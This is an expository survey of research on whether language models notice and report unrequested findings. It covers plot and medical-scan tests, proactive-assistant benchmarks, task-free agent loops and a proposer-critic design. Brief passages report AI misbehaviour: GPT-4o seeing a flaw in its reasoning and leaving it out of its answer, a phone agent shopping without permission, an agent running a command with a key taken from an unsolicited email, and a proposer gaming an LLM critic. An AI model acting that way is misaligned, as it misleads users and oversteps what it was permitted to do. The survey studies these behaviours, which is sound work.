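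A more systematic test followed in November 2025. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, Couch and Altman (2025) secretly altered well-known datasets in 11 ways, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plot the data and describe the result. One alteration reversed the horsepower figures, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel. All three models at least once described the usual trend, the opposite of what their plot showed. In another altered dataset, larger diamonds were cheaper, and Posit, the software company whose coding agents had prompted the test, reported that no model ever noticed.

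The models did better on 13 subtler cases with invented data, such as study hours and exam scores, but still missed about half of the anomalies. Changing the instructions made little difference. The user had asked what the plot showed and the models got it wrong, so they weren't withholding something they had detected. They seem to have reported what they had learned about cars and diamonds in training.

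*Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, blames the opposite problem, that the system had no internal model of what to expect. In one of its robotics experiments, the robot never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, and the system recorded every attempt as normal. It also accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as ordinary evidence. A model with no expectation and a model that trusts its expectation too much both fail to check what happened against an expectation. However, this account comes from the developers' own experience, and they did not test their explanation.

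### Findings outside the task

In the plot tests, the model had to see the anomaly. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) removed that difficulty by putting the important finding in words. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of medical scans, each containing a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a tension pneumothorax (a dangerous form of collapsed lung). When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When asked for all clinically significant findings, every model mentioned it almost every time.

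A version with images produced a similar result. Shin added a yellow star to chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, although it nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. Shin cites an earlier experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules similarly failed to report a picture of a gorilla the size of a matchbook.

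The length of the answer seemed to affect whether the model mentioned the emergency. After a single narrow question about the nodule, the answers were short and almost never mentioned it. With three questions about the nodule, Haiku wrote more and mentioned the emergency in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still left it out.

Shin also tested three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. When asked about the nodule, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency, though only nine of its answers were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83%, and in 96% when the prompt forbade any other finding and warned that mentioning one would count as a failure. The sceptic's premise is therefore true of some models but not of Claude Opus 4.8. Shin suspects that developers differ in how much weight they give to obedience and to reporting danger during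 training, but he did not have the training records to check.

Shin also gave GPT-4o mini's reports and the original descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an open instruction to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. Claude caught every missing emergency, but raised three false alerts on 24 descriptions without an emergency.

### Requests with a false premise

Sometimes the problem is in the request itself. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 654 requests that did not fit the accompanying image. A request might refer to an object that wasn't there or to one of several that looked alike, rely on a web page with contradictory information, or ask for something impossible. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31% of cases and GPT-4o in 35%. When asked a yes-or-no question about the problem, o3 was right 83% of the time and GPT-4o 65%.

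The direct questions made some models look more capable than they were, because every request in a category had the same flaw and therefore the same correct answer. That answer was always "no" when the question was whether a missing object was present, and always "yes" for contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL scored 96% on missing objects but 3% on contradictions, so it may just have tended to say "no". o3 scored at least 75% in all four categories, so it could evidently detect most of the problems. GPT-4o scored 29% on contradictions, slightly worse than when it wasn't asked about them, so it probably missed many of them.

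Yan and colleagues then told the models to write out their reasoning before the answer. GPT-4o identified the flaw in 41% of its reasoning traces but only 18% of its final answers, so in at least 23% of cases it noted the flaw and then left it out of the answer. The gap was 15 points for o3 and close to zero for the smaller open models, which rarely identified the flaw in either place. Writing out the reasoning first may have caused some of these omissions, because GPT-4o's answers had mentioned twice as many problems without that instruction.

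A system prompt telling o3 and GPT-4o to be cautious and to question requests raised their scores by about 15 points. Requiring a clarifying question worked much better, and both models then asked about the hidden problem more than 94% of the time. But every request in the test was flawed. A user with a good request would have had to answer a needless question. The requirement was also a hint that something was missing.

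In July 2026, Lavinda gave the free version of ChatGPT the results of a chemistry experiment, once without errors for comparison and five times with a deliberate error (*Known Good, Known Bad*, 2026). When asked to calculate and evaluate the results, ChatGPT noticed three of the errors. It found the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. In one of those two cases, it recognised that the units were wrong but kept a false conclusion that depended on them. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct version, so a model may catch more errors partly by doubting more in general.

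Six conversations are too few to estimate a rate. Lavinda cites a much larger medical test by Omar and colleagues, who added one invented detail to each of a set of patient descriptions. Under ordinary instructions, six models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50% to 82.7% of their answers.

### Assistants that speak first

Some assistants have a standing instruction to watch and offer help, which is the middle grade of autonomy. In *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), software recorded what a user did on a computer, and after each event a model either proposed a task or stayed silent. The researchers trained another model on people's decisions to accept or reject such proposals, then used it to score responses to 233 real events. GPT-4o detected about 98% of the needs for help, but only 48% of its proposals were acceptable. Some models offered help when the user had merely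 switched between programs. Claude 3 Sonnet made proposals much less often and detected 27% of the needs, yet only 37% of its proposals were acceptable.

*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) describes a chatbot for group conversations that forms thoughts in the background while people talk. It scores its motivation to express each thought and uses the scores to decide when to contribute. The scoring criteria came from a study of how 24 people decided whether to speak. The researchers compared the chatbot with simpler ones in a user study, but an open conversation has no answer key, so they had no clear way to measure how often it interrupted correctly. *Jarvis* (2026), a spoken agent for meetings, was tested with facts, gaps and distractions planted in the meeting documents, which let its developers measure whether it spoke at the right point and how far off its timing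 was.

Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, hid a workplace problem, such as an overdue task, among about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. The model had to find the relevant documents, identify the problem and choose one of about 25 actions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, scoring 0.40 out of 1 for their choice of action, with half marks for an incomplete one. People averaged 0.67, but they worked from short summaries without the irrelevant documents. Every set of documents contained a problem and the model had to report one, so the test did not measure whether models stay silent when there is nothing to report.

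*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats the moments when users turned to an AI assistant as the right times to help, and tests whether models can tell them from similar moments. Its data come from more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. Without further training, the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time. It caught 81% of the moments when users wanted help, and 61% of its interventions were correct. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 74%. The same number of machine-written examples raised it only to 62%, so models can learn better timing from real user behavior.

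However, a user who doesn't know that an invoice has gone out twice won't open an assistant to ask about it, so by this definition a warning about the duplicate payment would be a false alarm. Tang and colleagues measured how well models anticipate a request, which is useful but leaves out the items that most concern the sceptic.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having people judge whether each intervention was warranted. Ten models followed events in the lives of fictional people, searched their records, and acted or did nothing. These people's needs included risks and missing prerequisites that nobody had mentioned. Annotators accepted 73% of responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 70% from Claude Opus 5.5, including silence when it was appropriate. Both models stayed silent about 30% of the time. The published rates imply that Gemini was correct in about three-quarters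 of the cases where it stayed silent and 72% of those where it spoke. Qwen3.8-27B almost never stayed silent, and annotators accepted 55% of its responses.

Of the responses that annotators rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Only one annotator judged each response, so some rejections may reflect personal taste. But the same tendency appeared in all ten areas of life the researchers tested, from health to travel.

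Models also interrupt too early when teaching. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, showed models a simulated student's working 50 characters at a time and let them either wait or intervene once. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Across four models, the average intervention came 18% of the way through the working. People doing the same job on 30 brain teasers intervened less often and later. Waiting carried no penalty and would have given the models more working to judge. When the models saw the finished working and were told whether the answer was right, they intervened on fewer than 3% of the correct solutions.

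These models commented too much when assigned to watch, while most of the models in Shin's test commented too little when assigned to assess a nodule. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that the role in the prompt strongly affects how readily a model comments. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) found errors in both directions among phone agents. One agent failed to start a user's morning weather routine when it was due, and another opened a shopping app and began shopping without permission.

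### What an interruption costs

People can dislike an interruption even when the advice is good. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten players complained about a game assistant's unrequested help, mostly because of its timing. One said it offered advice while he was still placing a piece of track. Some of the same players liked its explanations when they asked for them.

*See, Foresee, Act* (2026) traces the idea of weighing help against the cost of interruption to Eric Horvitz's work in 1999. Suppose a useful remark is worth 10, a useless one costs 1 and silence is worth 0. If a fraction p of a model's remarks is useful, the average value of a remark is

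10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

If a useful remark gains 10 points and any other remark loses 1, speaking up has a positive expected value only when more than 1 remark in 11, or about 9.1%, is useful. A model whose remarks are useful 5% of the time loses an average of 0.45 points per remark, while one whose remarks are useful 20% of the time gains 1.2.

DeepSeek's precision of 61% seems comfortably above that threshold, but about half of the moments in Tang and colleagues' test called for help. Its results imply that it also intervened at about 52% of the moments that didn't. If users wanted help at only 1 moment in 20, the same rates would make about 8% of its interventions useful, and the average intervention would lose 0.17. The real figures should be better, because the researchers chose moments that were hard to tell apart. Even so, a detector that does well on a balanced test could often interrupt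 users who don't want help.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a correct warning about a ruinous clause does 10,000 times as much good as a useless warning does harm, warning is worthwhile as long as the model is right more than once in 10,001 attempts. A single confidence threshold would therefore be too strict for contracts or too loose for spelling.

*PRISM* (the method for proactive assistants, not the training method of the same name) uses this calculation to decide when to speak. The assistant estimates how likely the user is to need help and to accept it. It speaks only if the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold based on how harmful false alarms and missed needs would be, and it reasons at greater length only when the decision is close. *ProACT* (2026) uses a simpler check in group chats, where the model first diagnoses whether the current turn needs its help. Across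 five models, this raised the share of decisions judged appropriate from 65.2% to 89.6%.

A model with poor judgement can therefore be right not to report something that seems suspicious, but from the outside it looks the same as a model that detected nothing suspicious.

### Not noticing and not saying

A researcher can tell the two apart by comparing what a model volunteers with what it reports when asked. The researcher gives the model contracts to check for spelling, some with a ruinous clause and some without, and records any warnings. Then, in the same conversation, the researcher asks whether anything about the contract was odd. The results for two imaginary models might look like this.

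| | Volunteers a warning about the clause | Reports the clause when asked | Reports a serious flaw in a sound contract when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 12% |

The two models volunteer equally few warnings, but a standing instruction to give them would probably help model A. Model B reports flaws in sound contracts nearly as often as in bad ones, so the same instruction would mostly make it raise false alarms.

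This comparison can't prove that model A noticed the clause while correcting the spelling, because the contract is still in its context when the question arrives, and the question may make it look for the clause for the first time. The researcher should also ask a fresh copy of the model that has the contract but no spelling task. If the fresh copy also reports the clause 90% of the time, model A's later answer shows only that it can find the clause on request. If the fresh copy reports the clause much more often than the copy that corrected the spelling, the task has narrowed what the model looks at, as the reader suspected of GPT-4o and the gorilla.

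Evidence that a model noticed something is more convincing if it comes from before the model was asked about it. The best example so far is GPT-4o's written reasoning in Yan and colleagues' test, which described flaws that its answer left out. Shin's results are harder to interpret, because the models could report the emergency when he asked an open question but may have overlooked it while writing about the nodule. The results with the altered plots suggest that the models didn't notice the alterations, because they gave the wrong trend when asked directly.

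The wording of the later question also matters. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), three small models differed in whether they recognised a failure unprompted, but all flagged it once told it had happened. Lavinda's remark to ChatGPT about the teaching assistant revealed less, but it still implied that there was something to find. A neutral question must let the model answer that nothing was wrong.

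## What models do in loops with no task

The sceptic's last premise is that loops without human prompting do not give a model a sense of what matters. If a request narrows what a model attends to, removing it is an obvious remedy. The simplest test is a task-free loop, which feeds a model its own output with no critic to score it.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early open-source experiments in autonomy from 2023, had a language model write its own next prompts, so nobody had to type each step. But unlike in a loop with no task, a person still typed a goal at the start, and that goal determined which later steps were relevant.

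### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the goal as well. Each run lasted ten cycles. In each cycle, the model could think and use tools before writing a final response, which the software returned to it as a private note at the start of the next cycle. It also had a database for saving, searching and deleting memories between cycles. It had another tool for messaging the operator, the person running the experiment, who could reply but not start a conversation. The model could not run code.

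To encourage variety, the software compared the meaning of the model's reflections across cycles. It issued a moderate warning when similarity exceeded 70% and a stronger one above 80%, but the model could ignore both. Few warnings appeared within ten cycles.

Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the model gave itself a project and worked through it. In four it experimented on its own thinking, and in seven it philosophised about its own nature.

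| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in every run. If the 18 labels had fallen at random, about 0.5 models would have done so on average, so the consistency is probably real. It is less surprising given that Szeider set the temperature, which controls randomness, between 0 and 0.2, and runs with so little randomness tend to begin in the same way. However, Grok ran at temperature 0 and still produced all three patterns.

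### The negative pheromone

One o3 run shows most clearly how a model chooses when it has no task. The model first set itself the objective to "build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", then chose ant colonies as its subject. Computer scientists have long used algorithms that imitate ants to find short routes. Simulated ants mark good routes with a chemical trail called pheromone, and later ants favour the routes with more of it.

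In the third to fifth cycles, while examining how such algorithms fail, the model proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. Its formula divided a route's attraction by 1 + τ^γ, where τ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ controls how sharply it repels. With γ at 1, 2 units of negative pheromone would reduce a route's attraction from 6 to 6 / (1 + 2) = 2, while an unmarked route would stay at 6.

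Over the next two cycles, the model worked out how a toy case with two routes would behave. It also connected the idea to a known technique in reinforcement learning and suggested that negative pheromone could act as a soft shield against hazardous actions. It then planned an experiment in a simulated grid and wrote the program. In the last cycle, it couldn't run the program, so it stepped through the code in its reasoning and found four bugs, including a missing evaporation step and a possible division by zero. The run ended before it had fixed them.

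The choice of subject is the weakest evidence of selection, because ant colonies are a stock example of emergent behaviour and Szeider's account mentions no alternatives that the model considered. The third cycle is stronger evidence, because the model dropped its own stated objective, a broad survey, to pursue one idea. It was similarly selective later, when it compared negative pheromone to both reinforcement learning and recommendation systems and then developed the comparison that gave the idea a practical use.

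Finding the bugs also required the model to judge what was relevant, but this was easier because by then it had a goal, and a bug matters to anyone who wants a program to work. *TasteVal* found models strong at this kind of goal-directed judgement. The model deserves less credit for calling negative pheromone a "new idea", because it did not search the literature to check.

The idea wasn't tested against anything outside the run either. The closest the model came to a result was a prediction that its shielded agent would fail much less often than an ordinary one. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes the general problem. A loop that measures its progress from the conversation has no access to evidence outside it, so a run can look productive for as long as the model keeps writing about progress.

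### What the set-up contributed

Szeider's system prompt told the model it could do what it wanted, but also called it an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it "must proactively choose what to explore". A model that found nothing worth pursuing and stopped would have disobeyed the prompt. The experiment therefore measured compliance, though with an unusually vague request. The o3 run copied the phrase "continuous exploration" into its objective.

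Szeider also counts the pattern of reflecting and planning, which appeared in every run, as spontaneous. But the set-up may have produced this pattern, because the software passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflection and planning.

The operator also influenced some runs. In one Gemini run, the model began by asking about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and the model chose emergence as its first topic. A Claude Opus run moved from Gödel's theorems to empirical science after the operator questioned a connection the model had drawn. The run's final insight, that a finite life gives things meaning, followed the operator's remark about being mortal. The operator's influence explains the o3 projects less easily, since o3 sent fewer than one message per run on average.

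The same Gemini run shows that a model can call something interesting for little reason. The model predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. It called this failure a "fascinating result" and decided that consulting itself first was consistent with its nature. A successful prediction would presumably have confirmed its self-knowledge. If the model finds either outcome important, an observer can't use its interest to judge which outcome mattered.

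Different models also judged the same behaviour very differently. Szeider had each of the six models take over all 18 histories and rate its own supposed experience from 1, for none, to 10, for the full richness of human consciousness. The correlation between raters was only 0.23. GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Claude Sonnet's 6.9. Grok rated its own histories 1.0 and Sonnet's histories 9.3. Ratings of importance might vary less than ratings of experience, about which people also disagree, but these results are still a reason not to let a single model decide which run was remarkable.

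In a March 2026 lecture, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) described a more direct test of what models report about themselves. Four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and added a new requirement each time. With each action, they rated how unpleasant the situation was from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool that was described as restoring the model's "equilibrium" but only returned a reassuring message. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had almost no effect on the ratings.

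Szeider leaves open whether the message changed something inside the models or only the wording of their reports. Either way, a model's statement that a topic fascinates it may depend more on the surrounding text than on the topic, so the model's next actions are better evidence.

### An agent that set its own exercises

An agent that can change its surroundings might find more to notice. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a NeurIPS workshop paper, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B tools to read, write and list files. If the user supplied no task, the agent had to propose one, solve it and save a summary for later runs.

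The agent did well on the tasks it set itself. Over many runs, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that recognised perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to how often such programming exercises appear in the training data. The agent explored the files around it only when the system prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly.

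Some of the repetition came from poor notes. The agent would save a result without the task, or fail to record that it had finished, and then set itself the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to save the task, the action and the outcome together. The agent could write to its memory at any time, but it had trouble deciding what was worth keeping, which is a judgement of salience. When a user told it to prefer novel tasks, it did so in the next run, but it never saved the advice and soon lost it.

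A model with 4 billion parameters is a poor guide to how the largest ones behave, and o3 chose more ambitious work. Nachkov and colleagues think developers could train these skills directly, since training has probably never required current models to set their own tasks.

### Models talking to themselves

A task-free loop can also consist of two copies of a model answering each other. Anthropic reported the best-known example in May 2025, in the system card describing its tests of Claude Opus 4. The opening instructions were minimal, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence.

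The models then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space in place of sentences. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many starting points. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained a single emoji 2,725 times. Even in safety tests that gave the model a task or role, about 13% of conversations reached this state within 50 turns.

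Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers, discusses the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that a slight inclination, such as friendliness, grows stronger as each copy responds to the other. If every message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the conversation would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 messages but only twice as effusive after seven. This fits Anthropic's observation that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, with plenty of gratitude but usually no bliss.

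The explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a theme can dominate a conversation even if the model never ranked it highly. A slight bias toward the theme would be enough, as long as the loop keeps prompting the model for replies after it has nothing left to say.

The most common themes changed as Anthropic released new models. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, typically about its own experience.

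The endings changed too. Spiritual bliss appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 usually ended in exchanges of single emoji. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with repetitive talk about being unable to end the conversation. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question but abandoned it within a few turns. Anthropic describes "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective" across the models.

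A model may need very little outside input to sustain a project. When a user repeatedly sent Mythos Preview only "hi", the model expressed confusion for about seven turns, then began stories, fun facts or newsletters and developed them over 50 to 100 turns. The stories often reached a climax at a round number of greetings. Counting the greetings may have given the model a structure that its conversations with itself lacked.

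Spiritual bliss also appears in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had six models from six companies converse with themselves for 60 messages, and several converged on it. Only one of the six was a Claude model, so the theme can't come entirely from Anthropic's training. The conversations also changed how the models answered surveys about what the world is like, so the effect went beyond style.

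*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that single models from several families, without a second speaker, gave similar accounts of experience when the prompt kept directing them to their own processing. However, the prompt had set the subject.

Models also seem to drift when they are given a topic. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics for up to 20 turns. They converted each message into an embedding, subtracted the average for its topic and compared where the debates ended. Debates by different models began close together and then moved apart, while repeated runs of the same model ended in similar regions. The results were broadly similar when the models had neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

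Their numerical test of this separation is weaker than it appears. For each model A, they divided the average squared distance between its endings and those of the closest other model B by the spread of A's own endings. Written out, this is

score = (spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres) / spread of A

Ko and Geiping treat scores above 1 as evidence of separation, but the formula can't give less than 1. Two models with identical centres and equal spreads would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, and the highest score was 4.08, for Gemini Flash. The repeated runs are better evidence that each model has a characteristic destination. Since the measure removes the topic, that destination must consist largely of style and manner, such as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the discussion itself. We can infer little from it about which topics a model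 would choose.

### Twelve weeks in the open

Longer experiments with outside contact have produced less uniform behaviour. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents on several different models for about twelve weeks. A timer woke the agents regularly, and they had lasting memories, could use online services and could post in public. Nobody assigned them tasks, but each model call used up part of a budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget would stop running. The agents therefore had one standing interest, which was to keep running. This means the experiment was not strictly task-free, but it gives a standard for judging what the agents noticed.

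Masumori and colleagues counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the preceding 15 minutes. At first, the agents did little except react. In late April, the researchers removed two default instructions, which said that the agent had no independent goals and should stay silent when idle. They also began describing each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply and became dominant. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the spontaneity emerged from the agents' experience and how much came from the new wording.

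To measure drift, they compared what the agents wrote when nobody had messaged them. The silhouette score for a text is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the same agent's other texts and b is its average distance from the texts of the closest other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near zero means that the agents' texts are hard to tell apart. The average began near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and remained well above its starting level through June.

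The agents' concerns grew more different over time instead of converging on a single theme. In their shared chat channel, the score stayed near zero, and some exchanges turned into self-reinforcing loops. The agents ran on different models, which could explain some of the difference between them but not why it grew. Their separate memories and encounters are a more likely cause of that growth.

The agents sometimes noticed things that mattered to their survival. One exposed a fraudulent marketplace for paid work, and the group flagged it to warn the others. But another took an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent the email. The agents later began recording how far to trust each contact.

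None of the agents earned enough to keep running after its initial $600 ran out, and from May the researchers paid for up to $15 of activity a day. The first sale came around the 85th day, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of one agent's essays. The agents earned so little partly because some websites require a phone number or proof of being human. But Masumori and colleagues also found that a model that could solve an assigned problem was "markedly weaker" at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive.

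Agents with tasks also repeat themselves, so repetition in these loops does not reliably show that a model has run out of interests. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B proposed a tool call it had already made in 69.8% of tasks on a coding benchmark. The rate was 71.3% when software refused the repeated calls and returned the earlier results, but training aimed at the problem reduced it to 13.6%. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents with email and chat access that fell into wasteful conversational loops and answered harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. These agents failed to notice that nothing was changing, which is a lapse in salience detection with or without a task.

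### The howlround hypothesis

Drake (2025), in *'Neural howlround' in large language models*, proposed a mechanism that would make such fixation likely in any long loop. The name comes from the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. Drake hypothesized that topics gain weight as they recur in a conversation, so the model brings them up more, until it interprets everything through them and stops registering anything else.

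The evidence comes from two of Drake's own ChatGPT conversations. He had uploaded the text of an earlier discussion, which covered recursion among many other subjects, and told ChatGPT to "build on" it. In one conversation, the model came to relate almost everything to recursion. In the other, its answers grew shorter, and it began to freeze until he closed the browser window and rejoined. Both problems ended when he removed the uploaded text and the instruction.

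Drake suspected that ChatGPT had received the instruction again with every message. If so, there is little need for a new mechanism, since a model that is repeatedly told to build on a discussion of recursion will probably talk about recursion. He did not measure the model's internal weights or run a comparison without the instruction. Because he removed the text and the instruction together, he couldn't tell which had mattered. The freezing may also have been an ordinary software fault.

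He also relied on the models' descriptions of what the fixation had felt like, including one in which a model called his paper "brilliant". Szeider's experiment with the reassuring tool is a good reason to give such descriptions little weight. Researchers could still test the underlying idea by running the same conversation with the instruction sent once, sent every time or left out, and measuring how the probability of the favoured topic changed.

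### Preference or default

A default is what a system does when nothing in its context favours one option over another. A stable preference for projects or philosophy could be a default, and repeating the same run can't show whether it is one, because a real interest would also produce consistent choices. A better test would change the model's surroundings, for example by corrupting half of the saved notes after one of Szeider's agents has started a project. An agent that detected what was salient should stop to investigate, while one following a default would carry on as before. The *OpenLife* agents' warning about the fraudulent marketplace is the closest case so far, but it had no control condition.

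Anthropic's tests of task preferences also support the second reading. When Claude Opus 4 repeatedly chose between pairs of tasks, it strongly avoided harmful ones and somewhat preferred tasks that were easy or let it do as it liked, but it showed no consistent preference for any subject. Yet it turned nearly every free conversation to consciousness. A strong preference for that subject over others might have shown up in its task choices, although broad categories such as science and the humanities could have hidden it.

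These themes could still reflect salience detection even though they came from training, just as a person's interests can come from their upbringing and still be their own. But none of these experiments used a standard set beforehand to compare the topics a model chose with the ones it passed over. Until someone makes that comparison, o3's choice to write about ants is better described as a default. Its later decisions to abandon the survey for one promising idea and to look for faults in its own program are better candidates for salience detection, because by then it had a goal that made some things matter more than others.

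## Loops in which one model proposes and another judges

A model running in a loop without a task has no standard for preferring one thought to another. Gwern proposed adding a critic that scores each thought and discards nearly all of them, so the loop's ability to find important thoughts depends largely on how well the critic can recognise them.

### The daydreaming loop

The loop that Gwern sketched for language models starts with a store of facts or notes and repeats four steps.

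1. Software draws two items from the store at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. Gwern's draft prompt suggests several things to try, such as treating one item as a metaphor for the other or asking whether both describe the same problem in different fields.
3. A critic scores the result from 1 to 10 on novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software keeps the best results and adds them to the store, where later draws can pair them with something else.

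Gwern thinks pairs are probably enough, because a useful combination of three items can arise in two steps if any two of them produce an idea worth keeping.

Gwern gave two reasons to expect such a loop to work. First, judging is easier than generating. Most people can laugh at a pun they could not have made up, so a critic might pick out good ideas that the proposer produces only by luck. Second, the supply of pairs grows with every success. A store of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and one new item adds another 1,000. Gwern cited a toy model by the economist Charles I. Jones in which recombining ideas can keep innovation going even though people find the easy ideas first.

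The main drawback is cost, since nearly all pairs produce nothing useful. Gwern guessed from the human example that the loop would need at most about 20 units of daydreaming for every unit of requested work. Few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. Gwern therefore expected AI companies to run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results. Competitors could copy a model's answers to questions they knew to ask, but they wouldn't know which questions had led to the insights.

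### How accurate the critic has to be

Suppose that 1 pair in 10,000 yields a valuable idea, and that the critic passes 90% of the valuable ideas and 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented. For every 10,000 ideas, the critic will on average pass 0.9 valuable ones and about 100 others, so about 1 kept idea in 112 is good. More generally, if p is the share of ideas that are valuable, c is the share of those that the critic catches, and f is the share of the rest that it wrongly passes, then

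share of kept ideas that are good = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

| Change to the assumptions | Good ideas among those kept |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 112 |
| The critic catches every valuable idea | 1 in 101 |
| The proposer finds valuable ideas ten times as often | 1 in 12 |
| The critic wrongly passes 0.1% of the rest | 1 in 12 |
| The critic wrongly passes 0.01% of the rest | Nearly 1 in 2 |

A critic that catches more of the valuable ideas barely helps. A better proposer would help as much as a stricter critic, but the proposer is hard to improve much in a loop that draws its pairs at random. If a person took five minutes to read each kept idea, finding one valuable idea would take more than nine hours with the original critic and about 11 minutes with the strictest.

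A lenient critic also fills the store with bad ideas. Suppose the loop works through all 499,500 pairs in a store of 1,000 sound facts. With the original critic, it adds about 45 good ideas and 5,000 bad ones, and 97% of random pairs then contain at least one bad idea. With the strictest critic, it adds about 50 bad ideas, and 9% of random pairs contain at least one.

Growth in the number of pairs doesn't guarantee growth in good ideas either. Each good idea added to the store of 1,000 creates 1,000 new pairs, which on the same assumptions yield an average of 0.09 further good ideas that the critic catches. The store would need more than about 11,000 items for each good idea to lead to at least one more on average.

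Requiring two critics to approve each idea makes the filter stricter. If each critic passed 1% of bad ideas and their mistakes were independent, the pair would pass 0.01% of the bad ideas and 81% of the good ones, and about 45% of the kept ideas would be good. But two copies of one model will share many of their mistakes, and a second critic that always agrees with the first rejects no additional ideas.

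Gwern's claim that judging is easier than generating is true of many tasks, such as sudoku, but it only compares the critic with the proposer. A critic can be much better than the proposer and still pass far too many bad ideas. Critics seem unlikely to reach a false-pass rate of 0.01% on open-ended ideas, since changes in wording easily altered models' verdicts on novelty.

### Pleasing the critic

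In 2025, a reader of the essay objected that people had already tried using a language model as the critic, and that this made performance worse because the proposer optimized too heavily for the judgments of a critic that reasoned poorly. The reader gave no figures and suggested that people were reluctant to publish failures, so the claim is hard to check.

Another reader replied that the proposer doesn't need to know about the critic, because it can produce ideas as usual while a separate process filters them for the user. A simple model supports this. Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and each score is the idea's true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much. The top-scoring idea out of 10,000 will then be about 5.4 standard deviations above average by its score and 2.7 in true quality. Half of its apparent advantage is error, but it is still far better than a typical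 idea.

This protection weakens if the proposer trains on the critic's choices, because it can then learn to produce whatever the critic overrates. Gwern's design returns the kept ideas to the store and possibly trains on them. One variation also trains on the rejected ideas, labelling each idea as kept or rejected. Gwern called the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asked whether someone more reliable should review ideas before the loop saves them.

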